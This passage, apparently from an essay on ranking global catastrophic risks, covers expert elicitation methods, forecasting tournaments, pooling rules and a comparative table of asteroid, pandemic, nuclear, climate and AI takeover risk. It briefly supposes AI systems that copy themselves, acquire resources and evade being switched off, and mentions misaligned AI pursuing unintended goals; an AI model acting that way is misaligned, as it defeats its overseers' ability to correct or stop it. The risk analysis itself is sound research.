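Fouchier's figure shows how much the second term can matter. Its upper end is 3 in 100 billion a year. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is unsound, and that the risk would then be 1 in 10,000 a year, the lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby. The second term is 0.01 × 0.0001, or 1 in a million. The total is also about 1 in a million, over 30,000 times Fouchier's figure, and the calculation of safety factors contributes almost nothing to it. A person would have to be nearly certain that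 the model had left nothing out to believe the risk was as low as 3 in 100 billion.

For larger estimates, the adjustment is milder and can raise or lower the estimate. Someone who is 70% confident in Carlsmith's chain, and would otherwise put the risk at 1%, ends up at 3.9% instead of 5.1%. If they would otherwise put the risk at 20%, they end up at 9.6%.

The estimate of asteroid risk stays low even after allowing for mistakes in the survey behind it. In the earlier example, the survey cut the chance of a kilometre-sized impact this century from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. If there is a 1% chance that the survey is worthless and the old average still applies, the total rises only to about 1 in 84,000. The rise is small because the old average is itself low, whereas AI takeover has no comparable figure to fall back on.

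The analyst needs two more numbers to use the formula. One of them, P(X | not A), usually has to come from a cruder method, such as a base rate for a broad class of events. Deciding how far to move a doubtful estimate towards that figure is as much a question about ranking as about probability.

P(not A) should reflect how often careful work contains errors, which is fairly often. A coding mistake roughly doubled Marani and colleagues' estimates of pandemic risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby's paper gives 2 million as the lowest death toll from a laboratory pandemic, but its inputs (7 billion people, 24% of them infected, 1% of those dying) multiply to about 17 million. Such errors can survive peer review. Omissions are harder to spot, because reviewers can check only the steps that the authors thought to include.

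### How earlier estimates turned out

A few technologies have run long enough to test predictions about them. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers had said about 1 in 100. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, which is a rate of about 1 in 68.

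With so few losses, the true average risk per flight could have been anywhere from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. But the record is enough to reject the managers' figure, under which the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was about one in a million, compared with 39% under the engineers' figure. Someone who began 99.9% sure that the managers were right and the engineers wrong should have ended up 99.6% sure that the engineers were right and the managers wrong.

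The managers' number did not come from a proper fault tree, so its failure is more a reason to distrust confident institutions than to distrust models. NASA later applied a detailed risk model to the whole programme and estimated the risk at about 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. Even the engineers had been too optimistic about the early years. But NASA knew about both accidents when it built the model, and nobody has that kind of knowledge when a technology is new.

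Nuclear reactors are a fairer test, since the Reactor Safety Study published its fault trees before the major accidents. It estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's rate implies about one melted core. Five have melted, one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

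The five meltdowns were not independent, because a single tsunami knocked out the power supply to all three reactors at Fukushima. If they had been, the chance of at least five at the study's rate would be only about 0.4%. Counting three accidents instead of five melted cores raises the chance to 8%, which is suggestive but far from conclusive. The study also covered only American designs. American reactors have had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, and the study's rate gives a 22% chance of at least one in that time.

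The estimate was therefore probably too low for the world as a whole, perhaps by a factor of three to five, but may have been about right for the plants it described. A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, and could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. The fault trees were more useful for finding weak points. They showed that small leaks and operator mistakes were major sources of danger, and Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve that the operators misunderstood.

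Engineers revised their risk models after accidents with nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle, and then kept operating both. People could not do this after a permanent AI takeover, so they can correct a model of takeover risk only by watching the early steps, while failures are still recoverable.

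## Asking experts and combining their answers

Models of AI takeover and nuclear war depend heavily on people's judgements. Expert elicitation is an attempt to collect those judgements carefully. The analyst decides in advance who will answer, how to word the questions, how the experts will exchange reasons, and how to combine their answers into one.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's test questions

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In its usual form, as described in *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), each expert reads the same briefing and writes down an estimate with reasons, without consulting the others. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where the group agrees and disagrees, including the outliers' reasons. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor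 to sway the others and lets people change their minds with less embarrassment.

A three-round study usually takes three or four months, and specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. For a 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities. To cut the cost, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with language models, each playing a different specialist. They could check the answers to questions about how often AI systems had succeeded at cyber security tests. The two strongest models' estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rates, but the models' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time. The models differed most from human panels on long-range projections and open-ended counts.

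Another reason to be careful with AI panels is that more capable models sometimes forecast worse than less capable ones. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found this in forecasts of things that grow faster and faster and may suddenly change course, as epidemics do.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") also begins with private answers, but then lets the experts argue openly. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, and a best guess, then states how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. The best guess comes after the range because people who start with a best guess tend to set their range too close to it. After the discussion, the experts answer again in private, without having to agree. The discussion is useful partly because it exposes misunderstandings, as when two experts find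 that they define "AI takeover" differently but have quite similar views about how likely it is.

Analysts who use IDEA usually give each expert's second answer equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The truth should have a 5% chance of falling below the low value, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one, and a 95% chance of falling below the high one. Over 20 questions, the truth should therefore fall below the low value about once, between the low and middle values nine times, between the middle and high values nine times, and above the high value once. Cooke measures how far the actual shares, s, are from these expected shares, p:

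D = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The expert's calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated person would get a D at least this large by chance. An expert whose 20 answers split 1, 10, 8 and 1 scores 0.97. An overconfident expert whose answers split 5, 5, 5 and 5, so that half the true values lie outside the stated range, scores 0.00014. Cooke multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, since a well-calibrated expert can still know very little. Experts below a minimum calibration score get no weight, which would probably exclude the overconfident expert.

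Cooke's method works well when the test questions closely resemble the real ones. A volcanologist who can estimate the size of past eruptions probably knows something about the next one. For AI takeover, an analyst could ask about chip prices or test scores, but an expert could answer those questions perfectly and still have no idea whether an AI system would seek power. The method also suits quantities, such as the height of a flood, that can be checked against an expert's stated range. A takeover either happens or doesn't, and a single outcome is weak evidence about whether 5% or 0.5% was the better forecast.

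### Combining two very different answers

Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12% and another puts it at 0.01%.

| Pooling rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (12% + 0.01%) ÷ 2 | 6.0% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | √(0.12 × 0.0001) | 0.35% |
| Geometric mean of odds | √(0.12/0.88 × 0.0001/0.9999), converted back to a probability | 0.37% |

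If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the same expert estimates give 48 million expected deaths when combined by the arithmetic mean and about 3 million when combined by the geometric mean of odds.

The main argument for the geometric mean of odds concerns new evidence. Suppose both experts learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the first moves from 12% to 58% and the second from 0.01% to 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of their new answers is 29%. If the analyst had instead averaged the old answers to get 6% and then updated that, the result would have been 39%. It seems wrong that the order should matter. With the geometric mean of odds, the result is 3.6% either way.

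But that rule can also give an odd result. Suppose two experts agree that the total risk is 12.01% but disagree about its source. One gives 12% to a takeover by a company's AI system and 0.01% to a takeover by an army's, and the other gives the reverse. (This example assumes that only one of these can happen.) If the analyst pools the totals, the answer is 12.01%. If the analyst pools each route separately and adds the results, the answer is 0.74%, far below either expert's estimate. The arithmetic mean gives 12.01% both ways.

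The arithmetic mean is the safer choice because it keeps the parts adding up to the whole, which matters a lot since expected harm is a sum over outcomes. But one careless answer can dominate the result. Nearly all of the 6% comes from the expert who said 12%, so the analyst should find out how that person reached the figure.

Most large surveys report the median, which a few careless answers barely affect. But the median can hide the views of a large minority. If five people say 0.1% and four say 20%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 8.9%.

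Forecasts of zero also cause problems, because a single one makes a geometric mean zero regardless of the other forecasts. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 forecasting tournament, found that 3% to 6% of the forecasts on each of four extinction questions were exactly zero, and that most of these came from superforecasters. The analysis excluded the zeros for this reason, which removed the most sceptical people from the average.

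No kind of average accounts for experts knowing different things. Suppose two people both start at 1%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by five. Each will report 4.8%, so any average of the two will also be 4.8%, but someone who had both pieces of evidence should say 20%. This problem probably matters less for AI takeover than for many other subjects, because most of the people who forecast it have read the same arguments.

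### The 2022 tournament

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people once events have shown who was right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explained why this suits existential risk badly. Feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and it is hard to find short-term events that indicate how the long term will go. (If humanity goes extinct, there is also nobody left to pay.)

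The Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid these problems in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams. They then looked at another team's reasoning before giving their final answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and treats the results as the best available estimates of the risk of biological catastrophe.

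For questions whose answers nobody could check for decades, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The idea is that careful forecasters should end up fairly near the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to work out the truth yourself. In earlier experiments, this produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring. The organisers also paid bonuses for written arguments that other participants found persuasive.

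In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that reciprocal scoring assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth. If there is hardly any evidence to find, a forecaster can score better by guessing what the crowd thinks. The tournament's published medians now make that guess much easier.

The main results, as medians for each group, were these.

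| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

The figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those fields. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary of the results, reports that specialists and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, but the ratios for extinction are almost the same, with specialists in each field giving a probability seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters did. The ratio matters more in a ranking because expected harm is proportional to probability.

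The superforecasters ranked the risks differently for catastrophe and for extinction. For a global catastrophe, they put nuclear war (4%) ahead of AI (2.13%) and engineered diseases (0.8%). For extinction, they put AI first at 0.38%, followed by nuclear war at 0.074% and engineered diseases at 0.01%. They evidently thought a nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity but was very unlikely to kill everyone. The tournament had no question about climate change as a cause of catastrophe, and asteroids were included in a general category of natural dangers, so there are separate figures for only some of the five risks.

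The medians also do not show the wide disagreement within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for biological and nuclear dangers. This suggests that many answers reflected a general view of how fragile the world is, in addition to anything the person knew about AI. If so, some errors will be shared across risks, and averaging the answers of many such people will not remove them.

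The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates for every risk. This may be because better forecasters see less danger. But people also tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone whose opinion is close to the crowd's will predict the crowd well without being a better judge of extinction risk.

### Why four months of argument changed so little

The organisers hoped that experts and superforecasters would persuade each other. The participants had money at stake and months to exchange arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

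Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if they mostly looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would soon show they were wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

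Some participants blamed the format. They argued through written comments, often waited more than a week for a reply, and had to spread their attention over dozens of questions. One would have preferred to discuss a few central disagreements in depth on calls. Another recalled incoherent forecasts, such as a higher chance of something happening by 2030 than by 2050. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in catastrophic risk.

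Fewer of these excuses apply to the institute's later study of worried people and sceptics, which had only 22 participants. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. He thought they understood each other's arguments well by the end, but they still hardly converged.

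The two groups agreed that powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important areas by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

The study also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides' estimates closer together. The best one was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. One candidate was an independent evaluator concluding that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they expected the answer to change their estimate very little on average.

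The remaining disagreements are about the longer term and about how the world works, such as whether governments respond well to new dangers. The evidence that could settle them may not arrive until late in the century.

### Percentages or odds

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates, given as percentages, were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of the same group, the organisers first listed the odds of some everyday and rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

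The first of these is 750,000 times lower than 5%, even though respondents were asked about the same event. No other choice of method in this field has such a large effect.

The odds answers are not obviously better. The typical lifespan of species in the human family implies a chance of extinction of roughly 1 in 10,000 over a period this short. Modern humans are surely harder to wipe out, but 1 in 15 million would make them more than a thousand times safer, and that comparison leaves out the risks from nuclear weapons and other human inventions. Most respondents probably had no particular number in mind. Percentages led them towards the numbers people commonly use for elections and rain, while a list that included lightning and becoming president led them towards lottery odds.

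The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. It is also unclear how much the problem affects experts. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect, because experts mostly had opinions about these risks already and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that an effect this large could still matter if it were much smaller. If experts' answers fell by a factor of only 100, their 3% estimate for extinction from AI would become 0.03%.

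The participants may also have anchored on earlier estimates. The background material on AI listed seven, four of which were exactly 5%, and the experts' median of 3% is not far from that. More broadly, Karger said that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

### The first check on accuracy

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. The biggest surprise was the speed of AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

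| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters more so. The four outcomes favour the experts' view of AI progress, but by a good deal less than the ratio of about 65 to 1 obtained by multiplying the four ratios together. Multiplying them assumes that the outcomes were independent, but the same general advance lay behind all of them. The outcomes are also evidence about how fast AI would improve, not direct evidence about whether improved AI would be dangerous.

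By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.6 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

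Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, making it about as accurate as the simple rules or slightly more accurate.

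The institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on every long-term risk it examined. If the most accurate forecasters had all thought extinction unlikely, or all thought it likely, there would have been some reason to follow them. As it is, the short-term record gives no good reason to prefer either the 3% or the 0.38%.

It might still do so later. More questions will resolve in 2030, and 38 questions is a small sample, especially when several depend on the same trend.

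### Figures from 2025 and 2026

The most useful recent survey for ranking AI risk is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same people repeatedly. Its wave from 19 May to 10 June 2026 used the tournament's definition of global catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

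| Global catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Some experts who gave AI a large share argued that it would soon be involved in every kind of disaster, which raises the problem of overlapping causes again.

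To get a single figure, an analyst needs the probability of each scenario. In an earlier wave, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say that the world in 2030 most resembled the rapid scenario. If we treat that as a 23% probability of the rapid scenario and count every other future as slow, the risk by 2100 is 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%, or 3.8%. This figure is rough, partly because a prediction about how colleagues will vote is not quite a probability. Critics pointed this out, and the institute changed its wording in response. Futures between slow and rapid would also presumably carry more risk than slow ones.

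The panel expects smaller disasters to be much more common. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. So the superforecasters who answered this question were not generally relaxed about AI.

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues at first seems far more alarming. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. For each AI risk in their area of expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons for them.

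On average, the experts gave the use of AI for weapons and cyber attacks a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years under business as usual. Misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals people did not intend, is the category closest to AI takeover. The experts gave it about a 17% chance under business as usual and 9% with practical efforts to reduce the risk.

Much of the difference comes from the far lower threshold for catastrophe. If the death tolls of AI disasters followed a power law with an exponent between 0.5 and 1, like those tried earlier for historical disasters, a 21% chance of a million deaths would imply a 0.03% to just under 1% chance of 800 million deaths. That overlaps the 2026 panel's range of 0.08% to 1% by 2030. The two surveys' estimates may therefore be roughly consistent, though the comparison is loose because in the Delphi study a financial loss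 or the collapse of democracy could also count as catastrophic without any deaths.

The averaging method has an effect in the same direction. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the tournament and the 2026 panel report medians. Saeri and colleagues say the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and such disagreement can put a mean far above the median.

Their scale also had a gap between "severe" harm, which stopped at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" harm, which began at $100 billion. They had raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot test because some of the risks were already causing losses of more than $10 billion a year.

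Saeri and colleagues also warn that their participants were AI risk specialists without track records as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. Of the 826 experts they invited through their own list and nominations, 163 completed the survey. The results cannot show whether the others would have given similar answers.

### What a track record can show

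Cooke's method, tournaments and common sense all suggest trusting people who have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this fails for extinction, because someone can have a good record and still greatly overestimate very small risks.

They imagine two forecasters who predict separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One knows every probability exactly. The other also knows them but never gives a forecast below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. They ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would have the better score.

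One common measure is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The cautious forecaster goes wrong only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, and loses an average of about 0.0025 points on each. Spread over all the forecasts, that is 0.000025 points. Luck typically moves the score on a single forecast by about 0.3 points. The number of forecasts needed to see such a small difference through so much noise is roughly:

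(0.3 / 0.000025)² ≈ 140 million

This agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's figure, on the order of a hundred million. With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, they get about a trillion. They conclude that no one could detect this kind of overestimation in practice.

The arithmetic is correct, but the set-up makes the task harder than necessary. If both forecasters answered the same questions, as people do in a tournament, their scores would be identical on the 99% of questions where they agreed, and most of the luck would cancel out. About a thousand questions with true probabilities below 1% would then be enough under either scoring rule. Large errors would take fewer questions to detect. For example, if someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen.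 If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none.

The tournament had only 38 answers after three years, far short of 300, and only some of those concerned unlikely events. Seismologists have far more data and still struggle to tell which forecasts are better. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) examined tests in which researchers divide a region and period into thousands of small cells and record whether an earthquake occurs in each. When earthquakes are rare, the test often has a high chance of failing to separate two forecasts, and in some cases it favours the worse one more than half the time. Using more cells helps, but researchers can't divide a risk like AI takeover into 20,000 cells.

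A forecaster would also have to show skill on the right kind of question. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone with an excellent record on elections who predicts that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe it, because predicting elections has so little in common with predicting aliens. This objection is stronger than the one about numbers, because no number of election forecasts would answer it.

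Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage people to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the logarithmic score heavily penalizes very low forecasts when the event happens, and that a forecast of zero then scores minus infinity. A forecaster who says 1% instead of 0.01% loses only about 0.01 points if the event doesn't happen, but gains 4.6 if it does. Narayanan and Kapoor say an unsure forecaster should therefore choose a number towards the top of their range.

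Under the scoring rule, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.505%. This is well above 0.1%, the middle of their range in factors of ten, but it is the number needed to calculate expected harm. The incentive distorts the estimate only if a reader wants something other than the average.

Selection bias is harder to dismiss. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI will transform the world, and then work among others who believe the same. Among people who work on AI safety, they say, giving a high probability of doom has become a sign of commitment. They suspect that forecasters have a milder version of the problem, since many of them have links to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about extinction. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts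 and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup.

This could explain part of the gap between the groups, but it doesn't show which group is closer to the truth. People may join a movement because they are already worried, or they may become worried by studying the subject. The superforecasters, who had far fewer such links, still put the chance of extinction from AI at about 1 in 260, which is not negligible.

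Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI, so high estimates are the ones that need defending. That may be a reasonable rule for deciding when a government can limit people's freedom, but it is a poor one for a ranking, where underestimates do as much damage as overestimates. The 2025 check found that nearly everyone had underestimated how quickly AI would improve, which is an error in the direction they set aside. They also say that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts because specialists have generally forecast worse, but the two groups were about equally accurate on the tournament's short-term questions.

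Karger argues that the forecasts can be useful even if they are inaccurate. Politicians who debate AI and extinction already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, usually without saying how large. Published forecasts give people something definite to disagree with, and repeated surveys can show how opinion changes, as surveys of expected inflation have done for decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, because these resolve often enough to show who predicts them well. An analyst could use forecasters' track records to decide whom to trust on whether progress will be slow or rapid. Those records would help much less with the 2% and 10% estimates, which are judgements about what happens afterwards.

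## Putting the risks in order

Each of the five risks now has at least one usable estimate, so an analyst can put them in a single table. Each probability is the chance that the risk will kill more than 10% of humanity within any five-year period before 2100.

| Risk | Probability by 2100 | Source and kind of evidence | Range | Severity | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | 0.0007% | Telescope surveys, orbital physics | 0.00004% to 0.015% | From nobody to everybody | About 500 |
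| Natural pandemic | 2% | Record of epidemics, extended to larger ones | 0.3% to 6% | Usually far below 1% of humanity, occasionally far more | 2.5 million |
| Nuclear war | 4% | Superforecasters' judgement | 1.4% to 12% | From one city to billions | 500,000 |
| Climate change | Under 1% | Models of warming, guesses about societies | No reliable range | Steady deaths, with some chance of mass famine | 370,000 |
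| AI takeover | 2.1% | Superforecasters' judgement | 0.1% to 20% | From nobody to everybody | 600,000 |

The asteroid probability covers kilometre-sized objects that surveys have not yet found. The upper end of the range assumes the surveys are worthless, and the lower end includes only undiscovered objects about 3 kilometres across.

Most of the expected deaths from asteroids come from smaller impacts. Averaged over the Earth's whole surface, including oceans, an area the size of the forest flattened at Tunguska contains about 31,000 people. If an impact like that happened once a century and killed everyone in the area, it would cause an average of about 300 deaths a year. An impact every 100,000 years that devastated an area the size of Spain would add about 80. Undiscovered kilometre-sized asteroids would add another 80 if each impact killed a tenth of humanity.

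The 2% for pandemics comes from Marani and colleagues' curve after the correction. The top of the range allows for the number of epidemics tripling, and the bottom reflects the sixfold gap between the two curves that Corral fitted to past death tolls. The 2.5 million deaths a year come from Madhav and colleagues' simulations. Extending the corrected curve up to the death of everyone gives only about 900,000 a year if each epidemic lasts a year, so the 2.5 million could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

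For climate change, Willis and colleagues put the chance of more than 4°C of warming at less than 1%. They consider 2°C catastrophic for some regions but not for the whole world. The table's "under 1%" is therefore based on the assumption that a global catastrophe would require more than 4°C. That could be wrong if harvests failed on several continents at 3°C. The 370,000 deaths are the Lancet Countdown's estimate of recent heat deaths due to climate change.

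The AI figure fits its row least well. It covers any global catastrophe that AI causes, including one started by a terrorist using an AI system, but excludes a takeover in which few people die. The ends of the range come from the sceptics and the worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's later study, who estimated the probability of existential catastrophe. The table uses the superforecasters' figure instead of the more recent rough figure of 3.8% from the 2026 expert panel because the superforecasters also answered the same question about nuclear war, which makes the two rows easier to compare.

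### Turning forecasts into deaths

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4% and of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. The specialists' estimates reversed that order, with AI experts putting an AI catastrophe at 12% and nuclear experts putting a nuclear catastrophe at 8%.

The simplest way to convert these forecasts into expected annual deaths is to multiply each by 800 million, the minimum death toll, and divide by the 74 years to 2100. The superforecasters' 4% becomes 32 million expected deaths, or about 430,000 a year. That is slightly more than the 370,000 heat deaths a year from climate change. Their figure for AI is well below the figure for heat deaths.

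| Expected deaths a year | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, minimum toll | 430,000 | 860,000 |
| AI, minimum toll | 230,000 | 1.3 million |
| Nuclear war, extinction counted in full | 500,000 | 1.4 million |
| AI, extinction counted in full | 600,000 | 4.2 million |

The last two rows allow for the fact that extinction would kill ten times as many people as the minimum:

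expected deaths = P(extinction) × 8 billion + [P(catastrophe) − P(extinction)] × 800 million

The superforecasters' medians imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with less than 2% of nuclear ones. By these figures, AI ranks above nuclear war once the deaths from extinction are counted in full. An analyst who used the same forecasts but counted only the minimum toll for each catastrophe would get that order wrong.

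The comparison with climate change is still very rough. A catastrophe that stopped short of extinction would probably kill more than 800 million people, perhaps several times as many. A nuclear war that killed 200 million would fall below the threshold, so it adds nothing to these totals. The climate figure covers only deaths from heat and is an estimate for recent years, whereas the nuclear and AI figures are averages over decades in which there may be no catastrophe. The difference between 370,000 and 430,000 is therefore meaningless, but no plausible correction would close the gap between either figure and the 500 for asteroids.

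### Three measures and three orders

The order depends on which harm the analyst counts. The next table uses superforecasters' figures for nuclear war and AI. For the other three risks, the last column uses Toby Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe over a century. The range for climate change also includes John Halstead's much lower figure as its bottom end.

| Place | Expected deaths a year | Probability of global catastrophe | Probability of extinction |
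|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Natural pandemic (2.5 million) | Nuclear war (4%) | AI (0.38%) |
| 2 | AI (600,000) | AI (2.1%) | Nuclear war (0.074%) |
| 3 | Nuclear war (500,000) | Natural pandemic (2%) | Climate change (0.001% to 0.1%) |
| 4 | Climate change (370,000) | Climate change (under 1%) | Natural pandemic (0.01%) |
| 5 | Asteroid impact (500) | Asteroid impact (0.0007%) | Asteroid impact (0.0001%) |

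Natural pandemics come first for expected deaths because moderately bad ones happen fairly often. They drop to fourth for extinction because a disease would have to reach and kill almost everyone, and humanity's long survival is evidence that this is rare. AI ranks higher for extinction than for expected deaths. It has killed far fewer people than disease so far, but forecasters think it is the most likely of the five risks to kill everyone.

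Using the specialists' figures for AI and nuclear war would put AI first in every column and leave asteroids last. Climate change and pandemics could swap places in the extinction column, because Ord puts the risk from climate change at ten times his estimate for natural pandemics, while Halstead puts it at a tenth of that estimate.

### The chance that one risk outranks another

A list of places hides how close some of the contests are. To estimate the chance that risk A is really greater than risk B, an analyst can treat each range as a 90% interval and assume that the uncertainty forms a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Then:

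P(A > B) = Φ( ln(a / b) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Here a and b are the central estimates, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Each σ measures the width of a range and equals ln(top / bottom) ÷ 3.29. It is about 0.65 for nuclear war and about 1.56 for AI, where the top of the range is more than 160 times the bottom.

| Which is likelier to cause a global catastrophe? | Chance |
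|---|---|
| Nuclear war rather than a natural pandemic | 73% |
| Nuclear war rather than AI | 65% |
| AI rather than a natural pandemic | 51% |
| AI rather than an asteroid | Over 99.9% |

The risk ranked second in the middle column has only about an even chance of belonging there. Replacing the 2.1% for AI with the 2026 panel's 3.8% would make first place just as uncertain. These calculations assume that errors in the two estimates are independent. They probably aren't, since people who gave high figures for one danger tended to give high figures for the others, but a moderate correlation of 0.5 would raise the 65% only to 68%.

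In this calculation, nuclear war is probably the larger risk, but AI has the higher average probability. Averaging over the whole curve, and counting anything above 100% as 100%, gives 6.5% for AI and 5% for nuclear war. If the true AI risk is at the bottom of its range, it is about 4 percentage points below the superforecasters' nuclear figure, but if it is at the top, it is 16 points above. Expected harm depends on the average, so a risk can rank first even though it is probably not the largest. AI's higher average depends heavily on the top of its range, which reflects the opinions of a small group of worried people.

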